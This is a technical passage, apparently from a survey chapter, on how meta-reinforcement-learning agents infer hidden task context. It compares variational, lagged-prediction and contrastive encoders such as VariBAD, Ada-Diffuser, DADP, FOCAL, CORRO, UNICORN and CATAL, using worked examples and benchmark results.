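Decoding future transitions matters because the agent will need predictions for states it hasn't visited. It also discourages the latent from memorising noise in past transitions, which doesn't help predict later ones. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes VariBAD as a combination of PEARL and RL², a method in which a recurrent network adapts only through its hidden state. Without the decoder and the variational loss, VariBAD reduces to RL².

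The extended reconstruction term has the side effect of favouring beliefs that are too narrow. In the push example at t = 1, the agent has one reading of 2 and the trajectory contains three more readings. The exact belief is N(1.6, 0.8), but the Gaussian that maximises the term for t = 1 on average is N(1.6, 0.235), because each future reading adds its precision to the optimum even though the encoder hasn't received it. The mean is right, but the variance is less than a third of what it should be.

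This does not necessarily ruin the policy, because it receives both the mean and the variance and can learn from returns what a given variance indicates. *VariBAD* tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal. The decoder learned to predict no reward in cells the agent had already visited, and the latent's variance fell almost to zero once the agent found the goal. The agent's behaviour was generally close to Bayes-optimal, and exactly Bayes-optimal in 4 of 20 training runs. RL² also came close but was never exactly Bayes-optimal.

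The loss can in principle pass the policy's gradient into the encoder, but neither the VariBAD experiments nor *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* used that gradient. This suits offline learning, because an encoder trained only on the ELBO can learn from recorded trajectories alone and receives no gradient from an unreliable critic.

On the MuJoCo robots, VariBAD used a KL weight of 0.1 and a decoder that predicted only rewards. Predicting only rewards worked better than also predicting states, even for a walking robot whose physical parameters varied between tasks. However, in the push example, where the cost is s′², a reward decoder that receives s′ can compute the cost exactly without knowing c, so its loss does not train the encoder to infer the push. The full version, which also has a state decoder, would not have this problem. Neither version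 can represent a wind that changes within the trajectory.

### Ada-Diffuser: a prior that follows the context

The first training stage of Ada-Diffuser, the method that Feng and colleagues built on their four-measurement theorem, gives every time step its own latent cₜ. Here x stands for whatever the log records at each step: states alone, states and actions, or these with rewards. The stage minimises

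E_q[−log p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, cₜ)] + KL(q(cₜ | xₜ₋ₖ, …, xₜ₊₁) ‖ p(cₜ | cₜ₋₁)),

where k is the length of the past window. This is the ELBO with its sign reversed. When rewards are available, the decoder also predicts rₜ from the state, the action and cₜ.

Unlike in VariBAD, the encoder receives one future measurement, xₜ₊₁, as the theorem requires, and a learned network computes the prior from the previous latent. LILAC and DynaMITE-RL, two earlier methods covered in a later section, also use latent beliefs to track a changing context.

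A learned prior can reduce the KL term, as the drifting push from the previous section shows. That push has variance 4 and a correlation of 0.9 between steps. Suppose the previous push was 1.6. The right prior for the next push is then N(1.44, 0.76), and after a residual of 2 the belief becomes N(1.68, 0.43). The KL term for this update is 0.105, compared with 0.725 when the same residual updates the wide prior N(0, 4). The KL term penalizes only information that the prior doesn't already contain, so it stays small at every step when the context changes slowly.

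The ablations suggest that this latent needs continued training and a modest size. On the cheetah with a wind that changes at every step, the full method had a return of −73.5, compared with −103.5 without latents. When Feng and colleagues froze the latent network after the first 10% of training, the return fell to −110.4, which is worse than having no latents. Halving or doubling the number of latent dimensions made little difference, but at six times the original size the return was −102.4, almost as low as without latents. Feng and colleagues attribute this to redundant capacity and harder optimisation.

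Ada-Diffuser's latent can miss a hidden goal if x omits the reward. It is at least as likely to make the opposite error and capture too much, because a latent that may change at every step can absorb noise and other passing effects along with the wind. Feng and colleagues regard this as an advantage in environments without a designed context, where they compare the latent to a Bayesian filter that captures randomness in the environment and in the expert's actions. It may be an advantage for prediction, but it also means that a large change in cₜ is not by itself evidence that the environment changed.

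### When the latent goes unused

In the worked example, the encoder that returned the prior scored −4.919 because the decoder still depended on z. If the decoder also ignores z and predicts y with N(0, 5), the reconstruction term is −2.124 and the KL is zero, so on single transitions this empty latent has the same ELBO as the exact belief. This failure is called posterior collapse, and training can settle there because neither network can raise the ELBO by changing alone.

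The correct model achieves a higher log-likelihood than the collapsed model only when several transitions share a context. In the push example, its average advantage per task is 0.51 with two transitions per task and 6.2 with ten. VariBAD gets this benefit by decoding a whole trajectory from one latent. Ada-Diffuser decodes one step from each latent, so its learned prior has to link the steps.

A narrow log removes the benefit however long the trajectories are. When an expert cancels the push at every step, as in the earlier example, the decoder predicts just as well without z. The actions still reveal c, but the decoder already receives them as input, so encoding c in z doesn't raise the ELBO. The optimal z then carries no information, however large the log.

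A smaller KL weight makes collapse less likely but worsens calibration, as shown above. Feng and colleagues add a different safeguard in Ada-Diffuser's second stage, where a diffusion model learns to generate trajectories. The model reconstructs each measurement twice, once with a latent from the prior and once with a latent from the encoder, and a loss penalises the encoder unless its latent gives the better reconstruction. This directly targets a symptom of collapse, which is that the two latents reconstruct the measurement equally well.

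They also argue that the first stage itself protects the prior from collapse, because the ELBO has already aligned the prior with the encoder's output. This argument is weaker, because the prior and encoder are also perfectly aligned in a collapsed model. A healthy model differs in that its latent improves the predictions.

### When states outweigh rewards

Half-Cheetah's state has 17 numbers and its reward has one. If a decoder predicts all 18 with squared error and the errors are of similar size, the reward accounts for one eighteenth of the loss. When the hidden context is a target speed, which affects only the reward, the latent can reduce only that part of the loss. The networks may use most of their capacity to model the details of leg motion, and if the KL penalty exceeds the small gain from predicting the reward better, the encoder leaves the target speed out of the latent.

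The imbalance comes from the loss, not from the information in the log. Plain squared error amounts to assuming the same noise variance for every output. A decoder that learned a separate variance for each output would give more weight to a reward it can predict precisely. A practitioner can also raise the reward's weight by hand.

This account fits the earlier results that PEARL worked better with a critic loss than with reconstruction, and that VariBAD worked better when it decoded only rewards. Neither experiment isolates the cause, since removing the state decoder also makes the optimisation easier in other ways. With either remedy, the latent may omit dynamics that a new reward would make important.

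### When short-lived motion enters the latent

A latent can also predict well by encoding more than the hidden properties of the environment. *DADP* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a ball in flight when the recorded state contains only its height. If the ball is thrown upwards at 20 metres per second, gravity is −10 and each step lasts one second, the heights are 0, 15, 20, 15 and 0. To predict the fourth height from the third, a model needs gravity and the ball's current speed, which is zero at the top. The first three heights determine both, so the latent that predicts best contains both. A policy that conditions on this latent receives a description of the environment that changes at every step with the ball's speed, even though gravity stays the same.

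The usual method encodes the most recent transitions and predicts the next state. To remedy this, DADP separates the context in time from the transition being predicted, which Wang and colleagues call lagged context prediction. In its strongest form, the context window comes from another episode of the same task. The speed of another throw does not help predict this one, but gravity is the same in both, so minimising the prediction error trains the encoder to keep gravity and drop the momentary speed.

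DADP is related to the variational methods, but it has no prior or KL term, and its z is a single vector. The encoder is a transformer that reads 16 state–action pairs. One network predicts the next state from the current state, the action and z, and another predicts the action from two successive states and z. The loss is the sum of the two squared errors, weighted equally. The method needs a log divided by task so that it can pick a second episode with the same context. The lag applies only to training, and during use the encoder reads the agent's own latest transitions.

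The lag doesn't remove all information unrelated to the environment from the latent. A model without information about the ball's speed predicts best by using the average speed in the log, so the latent may contain that average. Wang and colleagues consider this a useful extra description of the task. But the average depends on how the behaviour policy threw the ball, so the lag doesn't remove policy habits that persist through all of a task's episodes.

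They measured the effect on four simulated robots, each with 25 settings of its physical parameters and an expert policy for each setting. After training the encoder, they fitted a linear classifier to predict from z which of the 25 settings a window came from. Random guessing would be right 4% of the time. For the walking robot Walker2d, accuracy was 27.9% with the most recent context, 64.9% with a context from 32 steps earlier and 99.3% with a context from another episode. An encoder trained with the true parameters and labels reached 99.8%. Accuracy ended at 99.9% for Half-Cheetah and 99.8% for the four-legged Ant.

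The spread of z within a single setting shows the same change more directly. In Walker2d, using the most recent context gave a spread 14.2 times that of the supervised encoder. Using a context from another episode reduced this to 0.9 times, so the latent no longer drifted while the physics stayed constant.

The one-legged Hopper improved much less, from 9.0% to 26.4%. Its 25 settings differ only in friction and joint damping, each ranging from 0.75 to 1.19. Wang and colleagues also varied body proportions or masses for the other robots, but not for Hopper, because its experts were unstable to train. As a result, the Hopper experts move in much the same way in every setting, leaving an unsupervised encoder few differences to detect.

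The supervised encoder still reached 99.0% on Hopper, which suggests that the windows contain the information, although some of that score may be memorisation because the probe used the training data. The prediction loss is more likely to be the bottleneck. If a small change in damping barely alters the next state, representing it does little to reduce the loss, whatever the lag.

The high scores on the other robots also call for caution, because each setting had its own expert and the classifier may have recognised the gait rather than the leg length. Wang and colleagues propose using probe accuracy to measure how varied the behaviour in a dataset is. A second test checked more directly whether z encodes the physical parameters, by using a small network to predict them from z. On Walker2d, the network's error fell from 476 times that of the supervised encoder to 3.2 times, but on Hopper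 it fell only from 28.9 times to 21.1. Even this test cannot rule out that the latent encodes the gait, since gait and parameters are correlated in the logged data.

The ball example also doesn't fully explain the results. The state of a MuJoCo robot normally includes its joint velocities, so a missing speed cannot be the main problem. Wang and colleagues point to higher-order quantities that the state omits. Another possibility is that the window right before the current step shows how the robot's present posture responds to torques, which a network can use without working out the length of a leg.

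PEARL and VariBAD have some protection against the same problem. PEARL draws the encoder's context separately from the transitions on which it trains the critic, so the two are rarely adjacent. VariBAD's latent has to predict hundreds of steps, and the current speed helps with only a few of them. RL², which has no decoder, sometimes lost performance when a new episode reset the cheetah to a standstill. *VariBAD* conjectures that RL² infers the task partly from the robot's own velocity, which a reset erases.

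Lagging the context helped only slightly when Wang and colleagues added it to Meta-DT, a sequence model that also conditions on a learned task latent. They compared a lag of 32 steps with the most recent context in six environments, four with varying rewards and two with varying dynamics. Scores rose in five, mostly by a few percent or less (from 397.4 to 399.8 on the walking robot, for example), and fell in the sixth, a simple navigation task. A cleaner latent seems to help less when the policy also receives the recent history as input.

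The lag also depends on the context being constant within a task, an assumption Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If the wind changes at every step, a window from another episode gives no information about the present wind, and the encoder can learn only what the episodes have in common. The training signal that removes the ball's momentary speed would also remove the momentary wind, which Ada-Diffuser's latent is supposed to track.

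## Training the latent context with contrastive losses

A variational encoder learns by helping a decoder predict the logged data. A contrastive loss instead trains the encoder, without a decoder, to give similar latents to context windows from the same task and different latents to windows from different tasks. This keeps the many dimensions of a robot's state from outweighing the reward in the loss, as they can when a decoder has to predict both.

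Fu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Effective Context for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, used a contrastive loss with online training. At each step they draw two separate batches of transitions from one task and one batch from every other task, and the encoder turns each batch into a latent. The loss falls when the first latent matches the other latent from its task better than it matches the latents from other tasks (the negatives). They argue that a critic's gradient is a weak and noisy signal for the encoder, and that a dynamics model may use capacity on motion that all tasks share.

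The loss requires a log divided by task, so that the learner knows which windows belong together, but it does not require the value of the hidden context. If the context changes midway through a task, windows from the same task no longer necessarily belong together. A later section covers DORA, by Zhang and colleagues, which uses a contrastive loss in that harder setting. Ada-Diffuser's "contrastive improvement loss", which guards against posterior collapse, differs because it compares two reconstruction errors rather than samples from different tasks.

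### Mutual information and the InfoNCE bound

Let M be a task drawn at random from N equally likely training tasks, and let Z be the latent that the encoder computes from a window of that task's data. Their mutual information is

I(Z;M) = E[log p(z, m) / (p(z) p(m))] = H(M) − H(M | Z).

Here H(M) is the entropy of the task, or the uncertainty about it before observing the latent, and H(M | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. With natural logarithms, both are in nats. For N equally likely tasks, H(M) = log N, so I(Z;M) ranges from 0, when the latent is independent of the task, to log N, when the latent always identifies the task.

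The learner cannot compute H(M | Z) directly because it does not know p(m | z). It can guess this probability from a score h(m, z), a positive number that is high when z resembles the latents of task m:

q(m | z) = h(m, z) / [h(m₁, z) + … + h(m_N, z)].

The InfoNCE loss is L = −E[log q(m | z)], the average penalty of a classifier that must pick the true task out of N. The average of log p(m | z) is at least the average of log q(m | z), because the difference between them is a KL divergence. Hence H(M | Z) ≤ L, and substituting this into the definition gives

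I(Z;M) ≥ log N − L.

Since q is a probability, it never exceeds 1, so L is never negative and the bound never exceeds log N.

The loss comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), whose derivation approximates a sum over the negatives by its average. *Decomposed Mutual Information Optimization for Generalized Context in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves the bound on mutual information without that approximation. Its proof also covers the more general case where the N candidates are a sample from a larger population. In that case the true mutual information can exceed log N, and when it does, the bound is necessarily too low.

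### A case with three tasks

Suppose the latent is a single number and three tasks have average latents, or centres, of 0, 1 and 3. A window from the first task gives z = 0.1, and the score for each centre is exp(−d²), where d is the distance from z to that centre.

| Task centre | Squared distance | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true task) | 0.01 | 0.9900 | 0.690 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.4449 | 0.310 |
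| 3 | 8.41 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The loss for this window is −log 0.690, or about 0.371. Subtracting it from log 3, which is about 1.099, gives the window's contribution to the bound, about 0.727 nats. The bound is the average of these contributions over windows from all tasks.

Almost all of the loss comes from the task centred at 1. Removing the task at 3 would change the loss by only 0.0002, so distant negatives contribute almost nothing to the encoder's training.

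The example also shows why the bound is a poor measure of information. If the encoder doubles every latent, the centres move to 0, 2 and 6 and z becomes 0.2. The latent carries the same information as before, but the loss falls to 0.040 and the contribution rises to 1.059 nats. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. Their small modification makes the estimates accurate, but it did not improve the learned representations on later tasks. They conclude that contrastive learning works because the score learns a density ratio, p(z | m)/p(z), not because it measures mutual information well.

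If an encoder can lower its loss by spreading out its latents, it may do so without learning more about the tasks. This may be one reason limiting the latent's range helps. When Nakhaei and colleagues squashed each latent coordinate to lie between −1 and 1, the return of a four-legged robot with a varying target direction rose from 453 to 863. The return rose from 670 to 764 on the half-cheetah with a varying target speed, and hardly changed on another half-cheetah test.

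### What the log N limit means in practice

With 20 training tasks, a common number in this literature, the limit is log 20, or about 3.0 nats. In the push example, n readings carry ½ log(4n + 1) nats about the push c, which is also about 3.0 when n is 100. A window of 1,000 readings therefore carries more information than a loss with 20 tasks can measure.

*Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) predicts that a powerful enough encoder will reach the limit on estimated mutual information after a few epochs whenever the true mutual information is larger. The loss is then close to zero, so further training does little to refine the latent. The limit grows only logarithmically with the number of tasks compared at once, so going from 20 tasks to 400 doubles it. An offline learner also cannot create new tasks, so the number of tasks in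 its dataset determines how far the limit can be raised.

### FOCAL and CORRO

*FOCAL* (2020) brought this idea to offline training with a loss based on distances. For two windows with latents zᵢ and zⱼ, the loss is

‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² if they come from the same task, and β/(‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ⁿ + ε) if they come from different tasks.

The first part pulls latents of the same task together. The second pushes different tasks apart, where β sets the strength of the push and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. With n = 2, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the penalties for the three centres above are 0.91 for the pair at distance 1, 0.24 at distance 2 and 0.11 at distance 3, so the closest pair accounts for 72% of the total. FOCAL trains the encoder on this loss alone, so the offline critic's errors don't affect the latent.

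FOCAL's encoder takes whole transitions (s, a, r, s′) as input, so it can tell tasks apart by their behaviour policies alone. The next section deals with this shortcut.

*Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2022) introduced CORRO, which changes the negatives to remove that shortcut. CORRO uses the InfoNCE loss with a real transition (s, a, r, s′) as the positive. Each negative keeps s and a but replaces r and s′ with a reward and next state that another task could have produced. In the push example, if s = 0, a = 1 and c = 2, then s′ is about 3. A negative for a task with c = −1 has the same s and a but a next state near 0. Only the outcome distinguishes the two, so the encoder has to use it.

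The log seldom contains the same state and action under several tasks, so CORRO needs a learned generator to predict the missing outcomes. The method is limited by the generator's accuracy on state–action pairs that a task's own log may not cover.

### UNICORN: ordering the losses

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Information Theoretic Framework of Context-Based Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, asked how these losses relate to I(Z;M). They split each transition X into the part that the behaviour policy largely determines, X_b = (s, a), and the part that the task determines given the first, X_t = (s′, r). The chain rule of mutual information then gives

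I(Z;X) = I(Z;X_t | X_b) + I(Z;X_b).

Their central theorem places the objective between two of these terms, up to a constant:

I(Z;X_t | X_b) ≤ I(Z;M) ≤ I(Z;X).

According to one analysis, FOCAL maximises the upper bound I(Z;X) and CORRO maximises the lower bound I(Z;X_t | X_b). Under this analysis, FOCAL can improve its loss by raising I(Z;X_b), which ties the latent to the logged behaviour, but CORRO cannot.

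The upper bound is sound, because the encoder receives only the data and cannot add information about the task. The lower bound is much weaker than it looks. With the constants that the proof drops, it becomes I(Z;M) ≥ −H(X_t | Z, X_b). For discrete data, entropy is never negative, so the right-hand side is at most zero and the bound is trivial, since mutual information is always at least zero. For continuous data, one step of the proof fails because it assumes non-negative entropy. Raising the lower bound can also leave I(Z;M) unchanged. With a single noisy task, for instance, a latent that copies the noise in s′ has positive I(Z;X_t | X_b), although there is no task information. The theorem is therefore better read as a description of what each loss rewards than as a guarantee that CORRO's loss increases task information. Li and colleagues note that CORRO's own proof of the lower bound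 relies on strong assumptions.

Equating FOCAL with I(Z;X) is also only loosely justified. The proof derives an InfoNCE-style loss from a later FOCAL variant and treats it as equivalent to the distance loss because both pull embeddings from the same task together and push those from different tasks apart. In the experiments by Nakhaei and colleagues described below, the two losses sometimes give quite different returns.

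The practical proposal is to combine both bounds. UNICORN trains the encoder with

reconstruction loss + [α/(1 − α)] × FOCAL loss,

where a decoder predicts the next state and reward from s, a and z. The reconstruction loss stands in for I(Z;X_t | X_b), and α sets the balance. A second version replaces both losses with a classifier that predicts the task's label from z.

Li and colleagues tested the methods on six simulated robot environments, with 20 training tasks and 20 test tasks in each. The agent received one trajectory from each test task before acting. The table gives average returns for logs of different quality on Ant-Dir, in which a four-legged robot must walk in a hidden direction.

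| Method | Mixed log | Random log | Medium log | Expert log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 217 | 67 | 171 | 229 |
| CORRO | 148 | 1 | 8 | −4 |
| UNICORN, contrastive and reconstruction | 267 | 81 | 220 | 279 |

CORRO failed on all three logs of uniform quality. Li and colleagues blame the generator, arguing that convincing negatives are hard to produce when tasks share few state–action pairs, as in narrow logs, or when their data look alike, as with random policies. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by running CORRO with perfect negatives.

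On the mixed log, reconstruction alone scored 220, almost the same as FOCAL's 217, while combining the two scored 267, so the two losses seem complementary. Adding a VariBAD-style KL penalty to the reconstruction loss lowered the score from 220 to 194 at a weight of 1 and to 162 at a weight of 5. The benefit of the combination varied by environment. On a half-cheetah with a hidden target speed, UNICORN and FOCAL tied at −22, while on a walking robot with varying physical parameters, UNICORN scored 419 and FOCAL 308.

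In plots of the latents, FOCAL seemed to separate the tasks more cleanly than UNICORN, but its returns were much lower. Li and colleagues suspect that FOCAL "blindly separates" tasks and so loses the structure that similar tasks share.

### Tasks that are nearly the same

Two tasks with friction coefficients of 0.50 and 0.51 need almost the same policy, but a contrastive loss treats them as different tasks, just as it does tasks with coefficients of 0.1 and 1.0. Worse, it pushes hardest on pairs that are already close in latent space. If the encoder spreads 0.50 and 0.51 far apart, a new task at 0.505 may land in a region of that space where the policy was never trained.

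However, the policy sometimes needs to tell similar tasks apart, and ordinary negatives help little because most of them are far away. *Improving Generalization in Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Cross-task Contexts* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents CTMRL, a method that tries to capture what similar tasks share while still separating them. It keeps a small set of learned vectors, called codes, and assigns each task's latent to the code with the most similar direction. The matched code then moves slightly towards that latent, as in clustering. A decoder has to predict states and rewards from both the code and the task's own latent, so each code comes to describe what its group of tasks has in common. A contrastive loss then separates the tasks within a group, using only other tasks in that group as negatives. If a group has just one task, CTMRL uses randomly chosen tasks from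 other groups instead.

He and colleagues tested CTMRL against seven other methods in seven environments. On unseen tasks, it had the best or joint-best average score in five environments, but its lead was clear only on Ant-Goal, where a four-legged robot must reach a hidden position. CTMRL scored −379 there, against −417 for the next method and −615 for CORRO. On the half-cheetah with a hidden target speed, it led by −108 to −122, which was within the margin of error.

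Removing the within-group contrastive loss lowered the return from −379 to −415 on Ant-Goal and from −108 to −132 on the half-cheetah. In the navigation environment Point-Robot, the return barely changed (−4.81 against −4.82). On the hopper's training tasks, the average return was higher without the loss (375 against 351), which He and colleagues attribute to overfitting. These results show that a contrastive loss can help, but He and colleagues did not test the same loss with random negatives, so the ablation does not show that similar tasks make better negatives than random ones.

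The return also depends on the number of codes. On unseen half-cheetah tasks, it was −151 with 2 codes, −108 with 16 and −131 with 64. Too few codes merge tasks that need different behaviour, while too many give nearly every task its own code, which removes the shared structure.

### Several factors varying at once

A contrastive loss can be low once the latent identifies the task, even if the latent omits some of the ways the tasks differ. Suppose 20 training tasks each have a different target speed and a different body mass. A latent that encodes only the speed can bring the loss close to zero, which leaves the encoder little training signal to include the mass. When a new task combines a familiar speed with an unfamiliar mass, the latent does not capture the change in mass.

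*CATAL* (Cong, Yu and Lan, 2026) reports a failure of this kind in CORRO on the half-cheetah. CORRO's latents formed distinct groups when only the target speed varied, but overlapped heavily when only the body mass varied. When mass and friction varied together, the latents still separated tasks to some degree, but no direction in latent space corresponded to mass or friction alone.

CATAL replaces the contrastive loss with three others. An independence loss reduces the statistical dependence between latent dimensions. A consistency loss keeps a dimension the same between two tasks when the factor behind it has not changed. A reconstruction loss makes the decoder predict outcomes after CATAL replaces the apparently unchanged dimensions with their average over the two tasks. CATAL has no labels for which factors changed, so it estimates this from how far each dimension moved between the tasks,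 and it weakens the consistency loss for dimensions that moved far.

This estimate is partly circular, because it uses the latent to identify which factors changed, and the result is then used to train the latent. The accompanying theorem also excludes factors that never vary and factors that vary between every pair of tasks. If the mass and friction of each training task are sampled from a continuous range, almost every pair of tasks differs in both, so both factors fall under the second exclusion.

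CATAL nevertheless did well when target speed or direction varied together with mass, damping, friction and inertia. The table gives average returns on 20 test tasks, first with values inside the training range and then with values outside it (for example, a mass multiplier of 1.3 after training on 1.0 to 1.2).

| Method | Half-cheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | −226 / −240 | 69 / 51 | 164 / 107 | 226 / 178 |
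| CORRO | −197 / −258 | 177 / 136 | 262 / 213 | 270 / 214 |
| CATAL | −150 / −184 | 197 / 165 | 290 / 244 | 318 / 256 |

The new constraints account for much of the gain. With all three removed, CATAL scored 244 in range and 161 out of range on the hopper, below CORRO in both cases. On the half-cheetah, the constraints mattered most in combination. Removing only the consistency loss lowered the in-range return from −150 to −201, slightly below the −190 with all three removed. CATAL's returns were also lower out of range than in range on every robot, so separating the factors did not solve extrapolation.

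### One encoder, several objectives

The methods compared so far differ in more than their losses. Nakhaei and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by training the same kind of encoder with a contrastive loss, one-step reconstruction, multi-step latent prediction, or combinations of these.

Their encoder maps each transition to a vector with ten numbers and averages these over the context window. A second network maps the robot's state s to a latent state x with 512 dimensions, and a dynamics model predicts the next latent state from x, the action and z. The model then continues from its own prediction, so that errors accumulate over five steps. The multi-step loss is

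Σ γʰ (‖predicted latent state − actual latent state‖² + ‖predicted reward − logged reward‖²), summed over h = 0 to 4.

A network could make the first part zero by mapping every state to the same vector. The reward term discourages this, and the targets come from a slowly updated copy of the state encoder that receives no gradient. The policy and value networks use x and z, but the dynamics model only trains the representation and is not used for planning in the main experiments.

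The researchers used nine locomotion and control environments and six random seeds. Each environment had 20 training tasks, 10 in-range tasks and 10 out-of-range tasks. In the few-shot tests, the agent received three trajectories from the new task. In the zero-shot tests, z started at zero and changed with every transition.

They first used two scores to measure how well the latent represented the hidden factors. Disentanglement is high when each latent dimension follows a single factor, and informativeness is high when the factors are easy to predict from the latent. The table gives both scores, in that order, for three robots whose target speed and body or link length varied.

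| Training loss | Cheetah | Finger | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 0.33 / 0.82 | 0.36 / 0.70 | 0.33 / 0.83 |
| One-step reconstruction | 0.36 / 0.54 | 0.25 / 0.57 | 0.20 / 0.38 |
| Multi-step latent prediction | 0.45 / 0.87 | 0.41 / 0.70 | 0.39 / 0.75 |
| Multi-step prediction and InfoNCE | 0.50 / 0.89 | 0.46 / 0.82 | 0.40 / 0.84 |

One-step reconstruction produced the least informative latents on all three robots, which fits the earlier argument that a decoder can neglect the factor that matters for the reward. FOCAL's latents were informative but mixed the two factors, as Cong and colleagues saw in CORRO. The combined loss had the highest averages, but its lead in disentanglement over multi-step prediction alone was within the margin of error on all three robots. Nakhaei and colleagues call one-step reconstruction "UNICORN-SUP", which is Li and colleagues' name for their task classifier,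 so the two papers' scores under that name are for different methods.

On the half-cheetah with a hidden target speed, the method with the combined loss scored 764 in range, compared with 516 for FOCAL and 586 for one-step reconstruction. But those two baselines used only the raw state, while the combined method also had a learned latent state. When the researchers gave FOCAL the same latent state, it scored 721, so about four fifths of the gap between FOCAL and the combined method came from the latent state rather than from the loss that trains the encoder.

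The fairer comparison uses the same latent state for every loss. The table shows few-shot returns on in-range tasks, then returns on the tasks the paper calls out-of-distribution.

| Environment and hidden factor | FOCAL | InfoNCE | Multi-step prediction | Multi-step prediction and InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, speed | 721 / 729 | 727 / 755 | 395 / 487 | 764 / 968 |
| Finger, speed | 790 / 794 | 958 / 869 | 706 / 767 | 967 / 979 |
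| Walker, speed | 623 / 619 | 842 / 783 | 522 / 508 | 836 / 833 |
| Cheetah, length and speed | 940 / 864 | 938 / 865 | 942 / 867 | 945 / 861 |
| Walker, length and speed | 930 / 740 | 948 / 793 | 905 / 757 | 935 / 792 |

Multi-step prediction alone did worst on tasks where only the target speed varied, probably because the 512 latent-state numbers outweigh the single reward. A decoder has the same imbalance. A contrastive loss fixed the problem. On in-range tasks, InfoNCE alone did about as well as InfoNCE combined with prediction, and Nakhaei and colleagues describe the effect of adding prediction there as insignificant.

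The combination's advantage appears in the second number of the first three rows. Those test speeds lie within the overall training range. The cheetah trained on speeds from −10 to −6, −2 to 2 and 6 to 10, and the test speeds came from the gaps between these intervals. The combined method scored higher on the unfamiliar speeds (968) than on the familiar ones (764), probably because the gaps contain no speeds near the extremes. In the last two rows, where lengths and speeds did lie beyond the training limits, InfoNCE alone and the combination were practically tied. The experiment supports adding prediction to help a contrastive latent interpolate, but gives little evidence that it helps the latent extrapolate.

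Entirely new environments were even harder. In a robot-arm benchmark with 10 training environments and 5 different test environments, the combined method succeeded in 83.5% of attempts in training environments and 15.0% in test environments. FOCAL's success rates were 43.3% and 5.0%.

### Where the value error comes from

Nakhaei and colleagues also asked which part of the system limits performance. Their bound on a policy's value error, given earlier, splits the reward error and the transition error into three parts each. Abstraction error comes from information in the raw state s that the latent state x discards. Model error is the dynamics model's remaining error in predicting the next latent state or reward when it is given x and the true task. Task-inference error is the further change in the prediction when z replaces the true task. The bound adds the three, so a perfect context encoder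 would still leave the first two.

To estimate the three parts of the transition error, the researchers trained two extra networks that received the true task identity. The first predicted the next latent state from the raw state, and they used its error to estimate the abstraction error. The second predicted the next latent state from the current latent state, and they used its error to estimate the model error. They estimated the task-inference error as the difference between the second network's prediction and that of the model conditioned on z. All three errors generally fell during training, and task-inference error was usually the largest.

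That result suggests that better context inference would help more than a better model of the dynamics, but the measurement is rough. The theorem concerns the worst case over all states and actions, while the estimates use logged transitions, which may not include the states that the deployed policy visits. The task-inference estimate also compares two separately trained networks, which can disagree even when z identifies the task perfectly, so some of this error, the largest of those estimated, may not come from the encoder.

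## Separating the environment from the policy that collected the data

When a different policy recorded each task, the logs differ both in how the environment responds and in how the robot behaves. An encoder can reach a low training loss by recognising only the behaviour, but it then fails when the agent starts to produce its own context windows. A better loss or more varied contexts can sometimes correct this. In other cases, the logs do not contain enough information to identify the environments, so no training loss can recover them.

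### When several environments fit the same log

Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2021) call this second problem MDP ambiguity in *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose that in task A of the push example the push is +1 and the controller that collected the data kept the state near 0, while in task B the push is −1 and the state stayed near 5. These logs fit two environments with constant pushes, but they also fit a single environment where the push is +1 near 0 and −1 near 5. A neural decoder that receives s as an input can represent the single environment, so it can predict every logged transition without the latent z. Encoding the push in z then does not improve the ELBO.

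A contrastive loss separates the two tasks, but it can do so using position alone. Suppose the agent starts near 0 in an environment where the push is −1. The encoder receives positions near 0 and returns the latent of task A, so the policy plays a = −s − 1. The next state is −2 + ε and the average cost is 5, compared with 2 for a policy that ignores the context and 1 for the oracle. The state stays closer to 0 than to 5, so the encoder keeps returning the wrong latent.

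Formally, the data are ambiguous if one environment, combined with two different policies, reproduces the logs of two different tasks. Whether this is possible depends on which environments the learner considers. A learner that knew the push could not vary with position would need two environments to explain residuals of +1 and −1. Neural networks rarely have such knowledge built in, so Dorfman and colleagues prove that the data are unambiguous without it if, for every pair of tasks, some state–action pair behaves differently in the two tasks and occurs in both logs. In the example, every state–action pair behaves differently, but none occurs in both logs.

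The condition suggests that a half-cheetah task with a hidden target speed is less affected than a navigation task that gives a reward only near a hidden goal. In the half-cheetah task, the reward depends on the target at every step, so the logs of two tasks probably share some informative transitions. In the navigation task, each logged agent visits only its own goal. An agent that trains online can visit the states that would distinguish the tasks, but an offline learner can't.

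### Relabelling rewards across tasks

The general fix is to collect data for every task with the same mixture of policies. For each task, engineers repeatedly pick a policy trained on any of the tasks and record a trajectory with it. Dorfman and colleagues call this policy replaying. It requires collecting new data in the training environments, so they present it as advice for whoever collects the data.

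When tasks differ only in their rewards, the learner can do the same thing after the data has been collected. Suppose the hidden quantity is a target g, with cost (s′ − g)², and the targets are 0 in task A and 5 in task B. Each controller stays near its own target, so both logs contain costs near zero, and a single cost function that is low near both 0 and 5 fits them. The learner copies a trajectory from A, recomputes its costs with B's formula, which gives about 25 at every step, and adds it to B's log. Near s = 0, A's log then contains costs near 0 and B's contains costs near 25, so no single cost function fits both. The copied trajectory is valid data for task B because the two tasks have the same dynamics, so the same actions would have led to the same states.

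Relabelling rewards requires training tasks with identical dynamics and known reward functions. Dorfman and colleagues consider the second requirement mild, since practitioners usually write the reward themselves. It is harder to meet when the rewards come from a sensor or human ratings. Relabelling cannot help with a hidden push, because a push changes the next state.

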